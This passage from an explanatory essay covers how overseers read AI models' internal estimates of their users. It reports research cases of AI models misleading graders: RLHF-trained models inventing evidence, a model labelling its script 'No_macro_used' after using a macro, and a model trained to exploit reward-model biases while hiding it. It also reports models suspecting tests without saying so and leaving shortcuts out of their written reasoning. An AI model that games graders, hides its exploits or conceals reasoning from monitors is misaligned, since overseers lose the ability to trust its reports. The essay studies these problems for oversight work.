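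‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

The Anthropic researchers report how much of the variation between activations survives when their autoencoders turn activations into explanations and back. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the explanations lose 20 to 40% of the variation.

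The two copies could develop a private code, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the explanation means what it appears to mean. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also edited explanations and used the resulting change in the reconstructed activation to steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation and steered Claude with the change. About half the time, Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or a related rhyme. This result is relevant to simulation because the explanation contained information about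 text that Claude hadn't yet written, as a prediction of the user's next message would. However, the researchers found only a plan for Claude's own line.

The explanations can also reveal traits that a user hasn't stated, such as gender and occupation, and they became more accurate on tests of these traits during training. But a language model that only read the conversation would probably do well on the same tests. As with Garg's audit of probes, accuracy alone doesn't show that the chatbot had already inferred the traits.

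An early version of Opus 4.6 provided better evidence when it sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Well before the reply began, the explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. One message mentioned vodka, but Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The wrong belief about the user had changed the answer, and nobody would have thought to train a probe for it.

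The method's main weakness is that the verbaliser invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

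An overseer can catch an invented quotation by reading the conversation, but an invented prediction of the user's reaction is much harder to catch. If an explanation contains "expects the user to feel guilty", the verbaliser may have invented it. The overseer could check whether the claim recurs across tokens, then edit the claim and see whether the reply changes.

An overseer could also miss a suspicion by reading the explanations at the wrong tokens. In one transcript, Claude wrote that it suspected a test, but the suspicion didn't appear in the explanations at neighbouring tokens. Explaining every token would take a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider this impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens. A developer might therefore use probes to monitor all conversations and reserve the autoencoder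 for those that look suspicious.

### The human simulator

Overseers often have to judge answers without knowing the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes the resulting problem. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what the vault's camera will show, and may do so by tracking what is happening in the room. Its overseers see only the video. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system may have detected the theft while the overseers think the diamond is safe.

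The overseers could train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions about the room from the system's internal knowledge. They would train it on cases where people can tell what happened. In those cases, two very different reporters would give the same answers:

- The direct translator reports what the system knows.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

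A truthful reporter and a human simulator give different answers when people would be fooled, which is when overseers most need the truth. Training may favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, a perfectly truthful reporter matches 990 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. The Alignment Research Center was looking for methods that would work even in the worst case, so its report describes how training could fail without predicting that it will.

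A human simulator has to separate what the overseer believes from what is true, which many current models can do at least in simple stories. It also has to predict what people would conclude from evidence they haven't yet seen. This second task requires simulation in the sense of the first section, because the simulator has to apply an update rule *T* to a person's beliefs, but it doesn't have to predict how that person will behave for the rest of a conversation.

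In the theft example, a reporter could learn the rule "if the screen shows a diamond, answer that it is safe". This rule summarises the raters' habits, and it produces the same false answer as a detailed simulation of a rater.

The difference would appear if the overseers changed how they check. Suppose they put a scale under the diamond, and the thief takes the diamond but leaves the picture, so the scale reads zero. A reporter that relies on the old rule will still say the diamond is safe, and the overseers will notice the mistake. A human simulator will say it is gone, because people would trust the scale. But if the thief also leaves a stone of the right weight, people will believe the diamond is safe, and the human simulator will agree with them. New checks can expose a reporter that relies on an old rule, but they only catch a human simulator when people can learn the truth from them.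 Otherwise, the overseers would have to look for the system's own knowledge of the theft, for example with the tools described above.

### Learning what graders accept

Training on human judgements has already produced more convincing wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained small models on human feedback or on rewards meant to imitate it. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training raised their approval without making the answers more correct. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems.

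The trained models learned to invent or select evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run. The models could have done this knowing only a few facts about evaluators, such as that evaluators have little time and run few tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the models predicted how a particular evaluator would read an answer. The models are far weaker than today's, so the result now matters mainly as an early demonstration of the problem.

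Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a possible example in a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a training task prohibited macros, which are stored sequences of commands. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script setting "No_macro_used" to true. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the autoencoder's explanations described the line as a way to mislead one. The model may have predicted that a grader would read the line and believe it. It could equally have learned to associate such labels with high scores, and some of the reasoning in the explanations may have come from the verbaliser rather than the model.

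In a simpler experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without further instructions, it always gave one. When the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the explanation of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The formula contained everything Claude needed to know about its grader, so Claude had nothing to simulate. Its behaviour also depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

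Learning a list of a grader's habits can also lead a model to behave in more varied ways. For an earlier audit, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Another, which could do real harm, was giving lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

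In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated auditors built on a Claude model tried to discover the motive behind this behaviour. They succeeded 12 to 15% of the time when they had the autoencoder but not the training data, and less than 3% of the time without the autoencoder. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases, such as a liking for chocolate, but not the general idea of exploiting a reward model. An overseer who saw only those explanations would have missed the motive.

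### Unspoken suspicion of a test

One of the most useful things a model can infer about its user is whether the user is testing it, and it can represent this without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and counted a transcript if the explanation for any of those tokens showed that Claude thought it was being tested. This happened on 26% of the problems in one popular coding benchmark and in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never voiced suspicion in the destructive-action tests. Anthropic reports less than 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

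No one can check these figures against what Claude believed, so the researchers changed things that should make a test seem more or less likely. Steering Claude towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measurement in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic never increased the measurement, though some of the decreases were too small to mean much. The percentages are still best for comparing tests, and they aren't the probability that Claude assigned to being tested.

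A model needs only a one-bit summary, "tester" or "ordinary user", to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The results don't show that Claude does this, but they limit what good behaviour in a test can prove. An overseer looking for manipulation would need to know whether the chatbot takes the simulated victims for real people. More realistic tests help, and so does reading the activations during the test. Asking the model afterwards is less reliable, because it might answer dishonestly or work out something it hadn't considered at the time.

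### When written reasoning stops disclosing

If a model writes "this user will believe me if I sound certain" before it answers, an overseer can read the prediction, but training can remove the sentence without removing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training puts pressure on the written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning and wasn't part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the answers. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same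 rate.

If the features in the answers are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Disclosed shortcuts fell slightly, from about 89 to 80, while undisclosed ones rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only the disclosed shortcuts would have thought the model was improving.

The model could learn this without simulating its overseers, because the pressure on its reasoning made certain words less likely. Similar pressure on phrases like "this user is easy to persuade" could teach a chatbot to leave them out while still acting on the same estimate.

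Developers can accidentally put this kind of pressure on written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several such incidents at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning). It warns that such training can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. If developers then use the affected models to produce examples of reasoning for later models, the later models may partly inherit the habit. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk assessment doesn't rely much on reading the reasoning. For a user model, the obvious safeguard is to compare the written predictions with the activations and with how the reply changes when someone edits them.

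### The privacy cost of inspection

Looking inside the network for a user model reveals things about the user. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, describes how people reacted to the dashboard that displays a chatbot's estimates of their traits. Some felt validated, while others felt under surveillance. One was uneasy about being analysed, but another preferred being able to see and adjust the estimates to having them hidden.

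A chatbot's estimates of its users also have commercial value. Weaver cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealer's chatbot, which could estimate how much a customer would be prepared to spend. The dealer could use a stored summary containing that estimate to set a price, or could sell the summary. A stored simulation would be more sensitive, because the dealer could test sales pitches on it before contacting the customer.

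Inspecting a network can create a record about the user that didn't exist before. If the network looks up a user's beliefs only when it needs them, the conversation contains the evidence, but no list of conclusions exists. A probe that runs on every message and saves its readings creates that list. It might record that someone is probably poor, gay or depressed, although they never said so and the network never used the information. Saving the raw activations instead doesn't avoid the problem, because a better decoder could extract more from them later.

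Wrong estimates can also do harm. One service may pass a false label about a user to another, and a display on a shared computer may reveal an inference, right or wrong, to the user's family. Weaver describes a workshop where participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes and that malicious people could misuse dashboards. They also proposed giving users access to the traits a system has inferred about them.

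A service could give users access to the estimates without storing them permanently, by computing them on request, showing them only to that user, and then deleting them. Developers could do much of their testing on conversations from volunteers, but volunteers may include few of the people a chatbot is most likely to exploit. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to target just 2% of its simulated users. To find that kind of targeting in real conversations, an overseer would have to identify who is vulnerable, and a list of those people would help anyone who wanted to manipulate them.
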